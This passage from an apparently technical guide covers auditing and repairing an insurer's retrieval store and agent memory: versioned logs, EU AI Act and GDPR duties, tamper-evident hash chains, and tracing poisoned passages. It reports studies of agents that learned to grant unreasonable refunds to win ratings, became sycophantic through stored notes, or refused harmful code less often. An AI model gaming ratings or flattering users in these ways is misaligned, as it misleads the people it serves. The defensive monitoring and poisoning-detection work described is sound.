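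Chunk numbers can also shift. If someone adds a paragraph near the start of a policy, the software may cut the whole document differently, and chunk 4 may now contain text that used to be in chunk 3.

One solution is a counter that goes up by one whenever the store changes. Each version of a chunk carries the counter values at which it entered and left the store. If version 1 of the note entered at change 4,100 and version 2 replaced it at change 5,300, an answer given when the counter was at 5,214 could only have used version 1.

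The counter also helps when a search misses something. The investigator can list every chunk that was live at change 5,214, compare each with the question, and see whether the burst-pipe exception in clause 19 was in the store and how it ranked.

This works only if the old versions are kept as long as the log. If compaction removes replaced chunks after a week, version 1 disappears on 27 May, before the customer complains. The insurer can instead move replaced versions to a closed archive that the assistant can't search.

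Copying the full text of each passage into the log would also work, and it would take little space. Five 100-word passages come to about three kilobytes, so 10,000 answers a day would add about 30 megabytes. But every log entry that used the customer's letter would then contain a copy of its text. An archive holds only one copy of each version, which is much easier to erase.

### What the AI Act and the GDPR require

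Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it goes into use. The article doesn't mention prompts or retrieved passages. It prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the reference database searched and the input that led to a match, which is a sensible model for other systems that search a store.

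Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An insurer that builds its own high-risk assistant is both provider and deployer. Financial institutions, including insurers, keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

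The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed these duties but didn't change the wording of the three articles. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including pricing life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

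These logging duties probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's home claims assistant, but the GDPR already does. Article 5(2), the accountability principle, requires a controller to be able to show that it follows the data protection principles, one of which is accuracy. It doesn't specify log fields or a minimum retention period, but an insurer that can't determine which date its assistant used would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the data accurate, or to give the customer any explanation it owes her.

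### The log as a store of personal data

A detailed log contains much of what the insurer has to protect elsewhere, including details of customers' illnesses, disputes and payments. It also shows what each handler asked and when.

The AEPD recommends a "selective no-log policy", under which shared components do not log the content of requests. The business process that made the request logs that content instead. The insurer's claims log would hold the question, the answer and the passage versions, while the model's log would hold only a request number, the time, the model version and the prompt length. An investigator can use the request number to match the two logs.

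The insurer can then set access and retention separately for each process, and sales staff can't browse claims questions. But engineers who suspect a fault in the model have to ask each department for examples, and an attack that touches several departments is harder to notice.

The AI Act's six-month minimum is subject to data protection law, so a customer keeps the right to erasure. When the insurer erases a letter, it should also erase the archived versions and any log text that repeats them. Lin and colleagues note that a record of which entries depend on which can omit the deleted text. The log could still show that an answer used "letter 4821, version 1, since erased". Nobody could then check what the passage said, so before erasing it, the insurer should find out whether a dispute gives it grounds to keep a copy.

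### Detecting changes to the log

Someone who made a serious mistake might edit the log to hide it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a record into a short fingerprint. The software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an early entry changes its fingerprint and every later one.

In the toy version below, each entry has a number in place of its text. The rule for computing an entry's fingerprint is to triple the previous fingerprint, add the entry's number and keep the last two digits.

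| Log entry | Its number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone changes entry 2 to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Note 7, version 1 loaded | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Answer 812 used version 1 | 45 | 81 | 82 |
| 3. Version 2 replaced version 1 | 7 | 50 | 53 |
| 4. Answer 845 used version 2 | 30 | 80 | 89 |

If an outside auditor holds the final fingerprint, 80, the insurer can't later present the altered log as the original, because the altered log gives 89. Anyone could defeat this toy rule by choosing a second change that cancels the first. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed so that finding two records with the same fingerprint is impractical.

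An administrator who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the whole chain, so the insurer has to deposit the final fingerprint somewhere the administrator can't reach. The administrator can still change entries undetected until the insurer deposits a fingerprint that covers them, so hourly deposits leave much less time for tampering than monthly ones.

A Merkle tree makes it easier to check a single entry. With the same four entries, the software computes a fingerprint for each one, combines the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2, does the same for entries 3 and 4, and combines those two results into a root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the insurer shows the auditor entry 2, the fingerprint of entry 1 and the combined fingerprint of entries 3 and 4. The auditor computes a root from these and checks that it matches the deposited one. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs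 about 20 fingerprints, and the auditor doesn't have to read anyone else's data.

With both methods, removing an entry breaks the chain. To allow erasure, the insurer can keep the text outside the chain and chain only a fingerprint of it. It should add a long random value to each text before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise someone could compute the fingerprint of every possible policy number and look for a match. The insurer can then erase a text by destroying it and its random value, and the chain still passes its check.

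An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the log since the last deposit, but not that the entries were true when the system wrote them or that the system recorded every answer.

### Signed deletions and proofs of correct search

A signed record that a document was deleted or a key destroyed proves only that somebody said so. A proof of absence is stronger. If the host arranges document numbers in order in a Merkle tree, it can prove that 4820 and 4822 are neighbours, and therefore that letter 4821 isn't in that version of the store. The letter could still exist in a backup, in a cached answer, or in the same store under another number.

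A host can also supply a proof that it ran a search correctly. It first commits to a fingerprint of the store, then proves for each search that the agreed procedure, run on that store, gives the results it returned. This would catch a host that used an outdated index or left out clause 19. But if the agreed procedure is an approximate search, even a correct run can miss clause 19. The proof also doesn't show that the passages are true or that the model relied on them. Such proofs take considerable computation, so they make most sense when the insurer doesn't trust its host. An insurer that runs the store itself can repeat disputed searches on the archived version.

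Signed histories of agent memories can have gaps too. Lin and colleagues describe MemLineage, which signs records of where memories came from and checks them before the agent takes a sensitive action. Its guarantee holds only if the system gives each critical source a weight above a threshold. If the agent's note about direct payment came mostly from a harmless estimate and partly from a false sentence in an email, whether the email counts as a source could depend on that threshold.

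### Finding the passages behind a bad answer

With a complete log, the investigator can often find the cause by reading five passages. Automated tracing is more useful when there are many complaints, or when someone has planted passages that don't look suspicious.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer a user reported. A language model reads the passages retrieved for the question and picks out the poisoned ones. The system removes them, searches again and repeats until it finds no more poisoned passages among the top results.

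This works well against passages that openly support the wrong answer, but it can fail when passages contain instructions that mislead the model doing the checking. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on nine attacks. On two sets of questions, it missed at most 1% of the planted texts in five of the attacks, but 54% to 87% in the other four, which are designed to make the assistant refuse to answer.

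The paper's own method, RAGOrigin, relies less on one model's judgement. It works down the search ranking in batches, has the model answer from each batch, and stops when enough batches no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores every text examined on three things: how close its embedding is to the question's, how well its meaning fits the question, and how strongly it pushes a model towards the wrong answer. It averages these scores, splits the texts into two groups, and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

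RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean texts and missed almost none of the planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each investigation took about two seconds and cost well under a cent. These results are impressive, but they come from attacks that planted five texts per question, while the insurer's wrong date came from one honest mistake. The method also always splits the texts into two groups, so it would flag some even if the model had invented the date. Zhang and colleagues treat deciding whether poisoning caused an error as a separate problem.

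Cui and Liu try to find the exact words responsible for a wrong answer, using a method called RAGCharacter. Starting from the logged prompt, it hides one passage at a time and reruns the model to find the passage whose removal does most to eliminate the wrong answer. It repeats this with sentences and then phrases, and finally halves the chosen phrase until only a short stretch of text remains. For the insurer, the result might be "13 March" rather than the whole file note, so staff could correct the date and keep the rest.

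In tests of PoisonedRAG attacks on Natural Questions, about 11% of the text RAGCharacter flagged was harmless, compared with about 93% for four methods that flag whole passages. But the scoring favours RAGCharacter, because the researchers counted only wrong answers that matched an injected answer, and the text they scored was usually where that answer appeared word for word. On MS-MARCO, the other question set, between 25% and 48% of the answers from five of the six models matched no injected answer, so the researchers excluded them. If a file note said "two weeks after the storm" and the assistant worked out a wrong date from it, tracing the error to that note would be harder.

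Tracing can also happen before the user sees an answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which measures how strongly each word in the retrieved passages influences the model as it begins to answer. If the same influential words recur in several passages, TRACE checks them again and may raise an alarm. At a balanced setting, it caught 88% of poisoned sets of passages and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. A stricter setting cut false alarms to about 8%.

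TRACE's false-alarm rate rose to 39% when legitimate passages strongly agreed with one another, though that test had only 17 questions. Insurance documents often repeat the same clauses, so the insurer could expect many false alarms. TRACE also needs the model's internal calculations, which suppliers of commercial models don't normally provide. It would probably miss a single wrong note because it looks for repetition.

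After finding the cause, the insurer should search the log for every answer that used the faulty note. A query for "note 7, version 1" might return 14 answers, three of which led to refusals. Correcting the note does not reverse those refusals, so someone has to reopen the three claims.

### Quarantine and repair

The first step after finding a suspect entry is to quarantine it. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), quarantined memories stay available for audit, but agents can't retrieve or act on them. This is safer than immediate deletion, which could destroy evidence or remove an entry that turns out to be correct.

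The insurer then has to deal with everything the entry influenced. The same paper describes a procedure that starts from a known bad memory and builds a graph of the memories and actions that followed from it. The procedure keeps any that trusted evidence independently supports, deletes or quarantines the bad memories, and reruns the affected steps. For the false note about direct payment to the repair firm, it should withdraw a later rule to skip payment checks for that firm. It could keep a note that the firm finished a repair on 2 June if the customer also confirmed this. Lin and colleagues report that the method improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but some faults came back later.

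Some products withdraw dependent entries automatically. Zep Agent Skills, another system in the survey, links each part of a learned procedure to the past runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the procedure disappears from search until it is repaired.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, tests recovery by planting 30 bad memories of five kinds. The score combines the share of bad entries removed (*e*), the share of useful memory kept (*k*) and resistance to the bad entries coming back (*r*):

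$$\text{score}=\frac{2ek}{e+k}\times r$$

If a repair removes 80% of the bad entries, keeps 90% of the useful memory and scores 0.9 for resistance, its overall score is about 0.76. Doing nothing scores zero because it removes no bad entries (*e* = 0), and wiping the whole store scores zero because it keeps no useful memory (*k* = 0).

Detectors that look only at an entry's content scored 0.036. They look for signs of injected commands and leaked passwords, but these entries were plausible false statements. Provenance and rollback worked much better. But no automatic method that preserved the useful memories could remove a bad instruction embedded in a legitimate entry from a trusted source. For example, a handler's note might read "customer prefers email, pay the repair firm directly", and deleting it to remove the payment instruction would also delete the customer's preference. *memorywire*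 quarantines such entries for a person to review.

### Rolling back without restoring erased data

Rollback returns the store to an earlier snapshot. This helps when the insurer doesn't know which entries are bad, but it also removes good ones. Suppose the agent saved the false payment note on day 10 and a handler noticed it on day 31. Restoring the snapshot from the end of day 9 removes the note and everything derived from it. If the agent writes 200 memories a day, the rollback also removes about 4,200 others.

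The insurer can recover some of these by replaying later changes from the log without the bad note. Lin and colleagues describe a system that does this for an agent's working state, but it depends on being able to repeat the agent's steps with the same random choices. For an ordinary assistant, it is more practical to reload entries that came directly from trusted sources and have a model write the summaries again. Neither approach recovers money already paid to the repair firm.

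A rollback can also bring back data that the insurer has erased in the meantime. If it erased the customer's letter on day 20, the day 9 snapshot still contains it. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback from time *t* to an earlier time *t*₀ as one that produces

$$P_t(L(M_{t_0}))$$

Here $M_{t_0}$ is the memory at the earlier time, $L$ selects its live contents, and $P_t$ applies the erasures and access rules in force now. Restoring the memory does not roll back the audit history, because that history records the erasures and access rules that must be reapplied.

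The insurer should first restore the snapshot to a closed copy. It can then apply its list of erasures, including those of summaries and profiles derived from the letter, as it would after restoring a backup. It also needs to reapply corrections and access changes. Otherwise the wrong date of 13 March could return, and a handler who left the medical team on day 15 could read medical files again. Cached answers from the affected period must also be deleted. The assistant should start using the restored store only after all these steps are complete.

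Lin and colleagues suggest asking the same test questions before a deletion, after it and after a rollback. The insurer can do this with the dummy letter it uses to test erasure. If the invented name in the letter disappears after the deletion but returns after the rollback, the restore procedure needs fixing.

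## Reviewing changes to the store as changes to the system

Suppose the insurer tests its assistant in March, finds that 1% of its answers to a set of risky questions are harmful, and approves it for use. By September, staff have loaded 20,000 more letters and the agent has written thousands of memories. The model and its instructions are the same, so nobody has repeated the test. Most software teams have to pass a set of tests before they release a changed line of code, but the insurer's assistant starts using new text every night without any tests, even though that text could change just as many answers.

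Attackers are one reason to test again. Honest documents and memories can also change how an assistant behaves.

### Harmful answers from harmless documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models. Each model answered each question once from its own knowledge and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search. An AI classifier judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with the documents, mostly for the worse. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five models.

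| Model | No documents | Documents judged safe | Documents judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Claude barely moved. Gemma appeared to improve, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions when it had documents to read.

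Some models used harmless text to produce harmful answers. One turned an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Others added dangerous details from their own knowledge, although they had been told to use only the documents. Something similar could happen at the insurer if it loaded a manual on recognising staged leaks and a customer asked how to make a leak look accidental.

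A later study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), only partly supports this. It gave five small open models documents that contained the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without it, or random safe documents. Harmful answers were most common when the documents contained the answer. With documents that were only on topic, the rate of harmful answers was near or below normal for three models, slightly higher for one, and clearly higher for Qwen-2.5-7B. The models behaved most safely with random documents, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the problem.

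An and colleagues' labelling method may explain part of the disagreement. They called a document unsafe only if two AI judges agreed, so some of their "safe" documents may have contained the answer. Both studies also used models that are now old or small. An operator can conclude from these studies that a new batch of documents may weaken refusals, but not by how much.

### Memories that change an agent's habits

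In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of software bugs three times and summarise the strategies it had used. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, even though nobody had retrained the model.

In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then suddenly began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The exact timing means little because the researchers tested the agent with only ten questions at a time. But an insurer's agent could similarly learn that goodwill payments end complaints.

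Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran a better-controlled test. They copied an agent's memory after every 200 tasks and asked the agent the same 40 questions with each copy, without letting it save anything new. They also asked each question with no memory. They counted a failure only if the answer was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and traceable to a stored entry.

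In two invented offices, failure rates reached about 30% to 50% for memory designs that searched widely through old material. The rate for a design that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers chose many of the questions because they had caused trouble in a pilot run, so rates in a real office should be lower. With randomly chosen questions, the rates were lower but still rose as memory grew.

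The comparison with agents that had no memory proved essential. On real emails from the energy company Enron, violations increased over time for agents with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. An insurer that only counted bad answers each month could wrongly attribute an increase to memory when the cause was harder claims after a storm.

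Lin and colleagues cite experiments where changing only the order in which a system consolidated its experiences changed its later behaviour, even though each experience was valid. Checking entries one at a time therefore can't replace testing the whole store.

### Memories that make an assistant too agreeable

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it sides with its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a mistaken belief in a conversation, then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken answer.

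On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation and 41.2% when it had only the notes taken by the memory program Mem0. On science and medical questions, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%. The notes tended to keep the user's claim and omit the assistant's correction. When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Notes of correct beliefs, however, helped models fix their own errors.

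*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* tested 16 models. Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. That gap may exaggerate the effect of saving the claim, since an agent is probably more likely to save a claim it already accepts. Newer models did far better. GPT-5.5 relied on the claim in 71% of runs with one agent program and 53% with another, while GPT-6-Sol did so in 15% and 13%.

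*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a median sycophancy failure rate of 97% across 18 models, the highest published figure. It is a poor guide to everyday use because they searched for memories and questions that provoked failures, and they counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad.

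### When a changed store becomes a modified system

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

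If the insurer bought a high-risk assistant, such as one for pricing health policies, and then substantially modified it, Article 25 would make the insurer its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The insurer could therefore take on those duties just by loading documents, if that counts as a substantial modification.

There is a good case that routinely loading documents isn't a substantial modification and so doesn't require a new assessment. A provider that sells a retrieval system knows its documents will change and can plan for this in the original assessment. Article 43(4) also exempts changes to systems that "continue to learn" if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. If routine loading did count, an insurer that loads letters every night might need a new assessment every morning, which would be unworkable.

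The counterargument is that Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system "and its performance". A provider that wrote "customers will add documents" foresaw the loading, but hardly a fall in refusals from 99% to 54%. Such a fall could also affect compliance with the Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

It is also unclear whether a retrieval system "continues to learn". Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. That description fits an agent that writes its own procedures much better than an index of policy wordings. But the index may not need the exemption, because the general definition already excludes planned changes.

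The sensible reading is that routine updates are not substantial modifications if they stay within limits the provider set and tested. Those limits should cover both content and performance. For example, the documentation could allow new policy wordings and customer letters as long as harmful answers stay below 2% on a named test. Adding medical records, or a harmful-answer rate of 3%, would then require a new legal assessment.

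Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, reported in June 2026 that the Commission's AI Office was still developing them. Until the guidelines settle what counts as a substantial modification, a provider should keep a record of the reasoning behind its limits.

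### When to repeat the impact assessment

The GDPR has a separate trigger for review, which can apply whether or not a system is high-risk under the AI Act. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Where necessary, and at least when the risk changes, the controller must review whether the processing still matches the assessment under Article 35(11).

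What a change allows the system to do matters more than how much data it adds. Another 1,000 complaint letters of the kind already assessed probably don't change the risk to each customer. Adding medical reports does change that risk, as does giving the agent a memory that builds customer profiles or using the assistant to refuse claims instead of just finding documents. In these cases the insurer should review the assessment before the change goes live.

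A year's worth of letters and memories may change the assistant's behaviour even if no single one triggers a review, so the insurer can schedule a yearly review and also let test results trigger one. It usually needs to rewrite only the affected part of the assessment. If a high risk remains that it can't reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

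### Sorting changes by their effect

The insurer can sort changes by how many answers they could affect and how much harm a wrong answer could do, instead of testing every letter, which would be slow and mostly pointless.

| Change | What it could affect | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting or erasing one customer's record | Answers about that customer | Make the change at once and check it afterwards |
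| Loading the day's letters | A few answers each | Automatic checks, with a full test each month |
| Publishing a new policy wording | Every claim under that policy | Questions about the policy, then approval |
| Adding a rule to the agent's shared memory | Every case the rule fits | A person reads it, then a targeted test |
| Changing the embedding model or search settings | Potentially every answer | Full test and release in stages |
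| Using the store for a new purpose | The legal basis and possibly the system's legal status | Legal review before any loading |

To test larger changes, the insurer needs a fixed set of questions with agreed standards for the answers. The AEPD calls this golden testing and lists it, along with tight control over updates, among its measures for agents. The set should include ordinary questions as well as risky ones, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everything would pass.

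### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the approved store gives harmful answers to 1% of risky questions, and the insurer wants to know if a new store raises this to 3%. A test with 50 questions is far too small. Even at a true rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no harmful answers at all is

$$0.97^{50}\approx 0.22$$

or 22%. To compare two stores, the usual approximation for the number of questions each must answer is

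$$n\approx\frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.01 and $p_2$ is 0.03. The value of $z_1$ sets how often the test raises a false alarm, and $z_2$ sets how often it detects a real rise. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.645 and 0.842, so

$$n\approx\frac{6.18\times 0.039}{0.0004}\approx 603$$

The insurer should expect about six harmful answers from the old store and 18 from the new one. Stricter requirements raise the number.

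| Requirement | Questions for each store |
|---|---|
| 5% false alarms, 80% detection | About 600 |
| 1% false alarms, 80% detection | About 980 |
| 5% false alarms, 95% detection | About 1,060 |
| As in the top row, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers | About 1,220 |

An insurer that tests every working day should use the 1% setting, because a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 12 or 13 false alarms over 250 tests a year. The bottom row matters because most operators will use an AI model to judge the answers. In the office tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, such a judge agreed with people about 91% of the time.

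Putting the same questions to both stores can reduce the number needed. If every question that got a harmful answer before still gets one, and the only changes are new harmful answers, about 340 questions are enough. In practice a model's answers vary between runs, so some will change in both directions by chance and the saving will be smaller. The questions also need to differ from one another, because asking one question 600 times only measures how the system answers that question.

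Targeting the test questions at what changed in the store helps much more. Suppose a new batch of documents concerns burst pipes, the subject of a tenth of the test questions. A rise from 1% to 3% overall could be a rise from 1% to 21% on burst pipes and none elsewhere. A few dozen questions about burst pipes would probably reveal that increase.

The new store should be compared with the version that the insurer originally approved, as well as with last week's. If the rate of harmful answers starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it will reach 3% after 20 weeks, and weekly comparisons are unlikely to reveal the increase. Running the same questions without memory as well, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, shows whether the increase comes from the memories or from a change the supplier made to the model.

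### Approving and releasing a change

A named person should decide whether a tested change goes live. For a new policy wording, that person should understand the cover, since an engineer may not notice that the assistant now misses the exception in clause 19. The AEPD also lists the four-eyes principle, under which a second person has to agree. The insurer could require this only for shared rules and for changes that affect refusals or payments. The approver should record the store version, the test results and the reason for accepting any failures.

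The insurer can then give the new store to 5% of its handlers and keep everyone else on the old one. Real questions will expose problems that the fixed set missed. If bad answers increase, the insurer can switch those handlers back while it investigates. Corrections, erasures and access changes must reach both versions during the trial.

### Letting people inspect memory and limiting its authority

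A handler who sees an odd answer should be able to open the memories behind it, edit them or switch them off, and ask the question again. Comparing the two answers side by side is much more useful than reading a long list of stored entries.

Editing the memory works better than arguing with the assistant. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* reports that, in tests with the model MiniMax-M3, editing the saved note cut reliance on the user's claim from 36.3% to 30.3% with one agent program and from 37.9% to 31.6% with the other. The model saved the claim in only about 23% of runs, so if the whole improvement came from those runs, reliance fell by roughly 26 percentage points among them.

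Memory stored about a user also shouldn't override the insurer's rules. Suppose a handler's profile records a preference for approving small claims without a report, but company policy requires a plumber's report. The software can put the two in separate parts of the prompt and state that the policy takes priority. Shao and colleagues tried a similar instruction, telling their coding agent to treat memories only as references. Refusals recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. For anything important, the insurer should enforce the rule outside the model, so that the payments system rejects a claim without a report regardless of what is in the agent's memory.

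Filtering memories before they reach the model can reduce some failures but increase others. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. A test set containing only risky questions would have shown the large improvement and missed the increase in the other failures.

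### What people can review when entries number in the millions

Nobody can read a large store in full. At 30 seconds an entry, a million entries would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work, and the agent would keep adding entries during that time. Reviewers may also trust the agent's entries too readily. The AEPD lists this tendency, called automation bias, as a separate threat, and also lists shifting all responsibility onto the user or human supervisor.

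Random sampling can estimate how common a problem is, but it is a poor way to find one dangerous entry. If a reviewer checks 300 random entries and finds none wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but a store of a million entries could still contain almost 10,000 wrong ones. A sample of 300 from that store would include a particular dangerous entry only 0.03% of the time.

The insurer's reviewers are more effective when they sample recent answers and read the entries behind them. An entry that influences 500 answers a week is then far more likely to come up than one the system never retrieves. Reviewers should also see every answer that led to a refusal above a certain amount, since a random sample could easily miss the most harmful cases.

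Automatic checks can examine every answer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the question and the retrieved memories before the model replies. It caught 97% of the violations in their medical office and 98% in their university office. Its overall scores imply that only about half of its alarms were correct in the medical office, and about two-fifths in the university office. The share of correct alarms would be even lower in ordinary work, where violations are rarer. An insurer could respond to an alarm by answering without memory, which costs far less than sending every case to a person. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes a more direct check, which estimates how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour while the agent is running.

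Narrower write permissions reduce what people have to review. The insurer might let the agent save a customer's language and preferred contact method by choosing from a list, which software can check completely. Free-text notes could stay within one claim and expire when it closes. Only a person could turn a note into a rule for other customers. If the agent proposes 20 such rules a week, a claims manager can read all of them.

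The agent will lose some useful observations this way, which matters most for complex claims that last for months.
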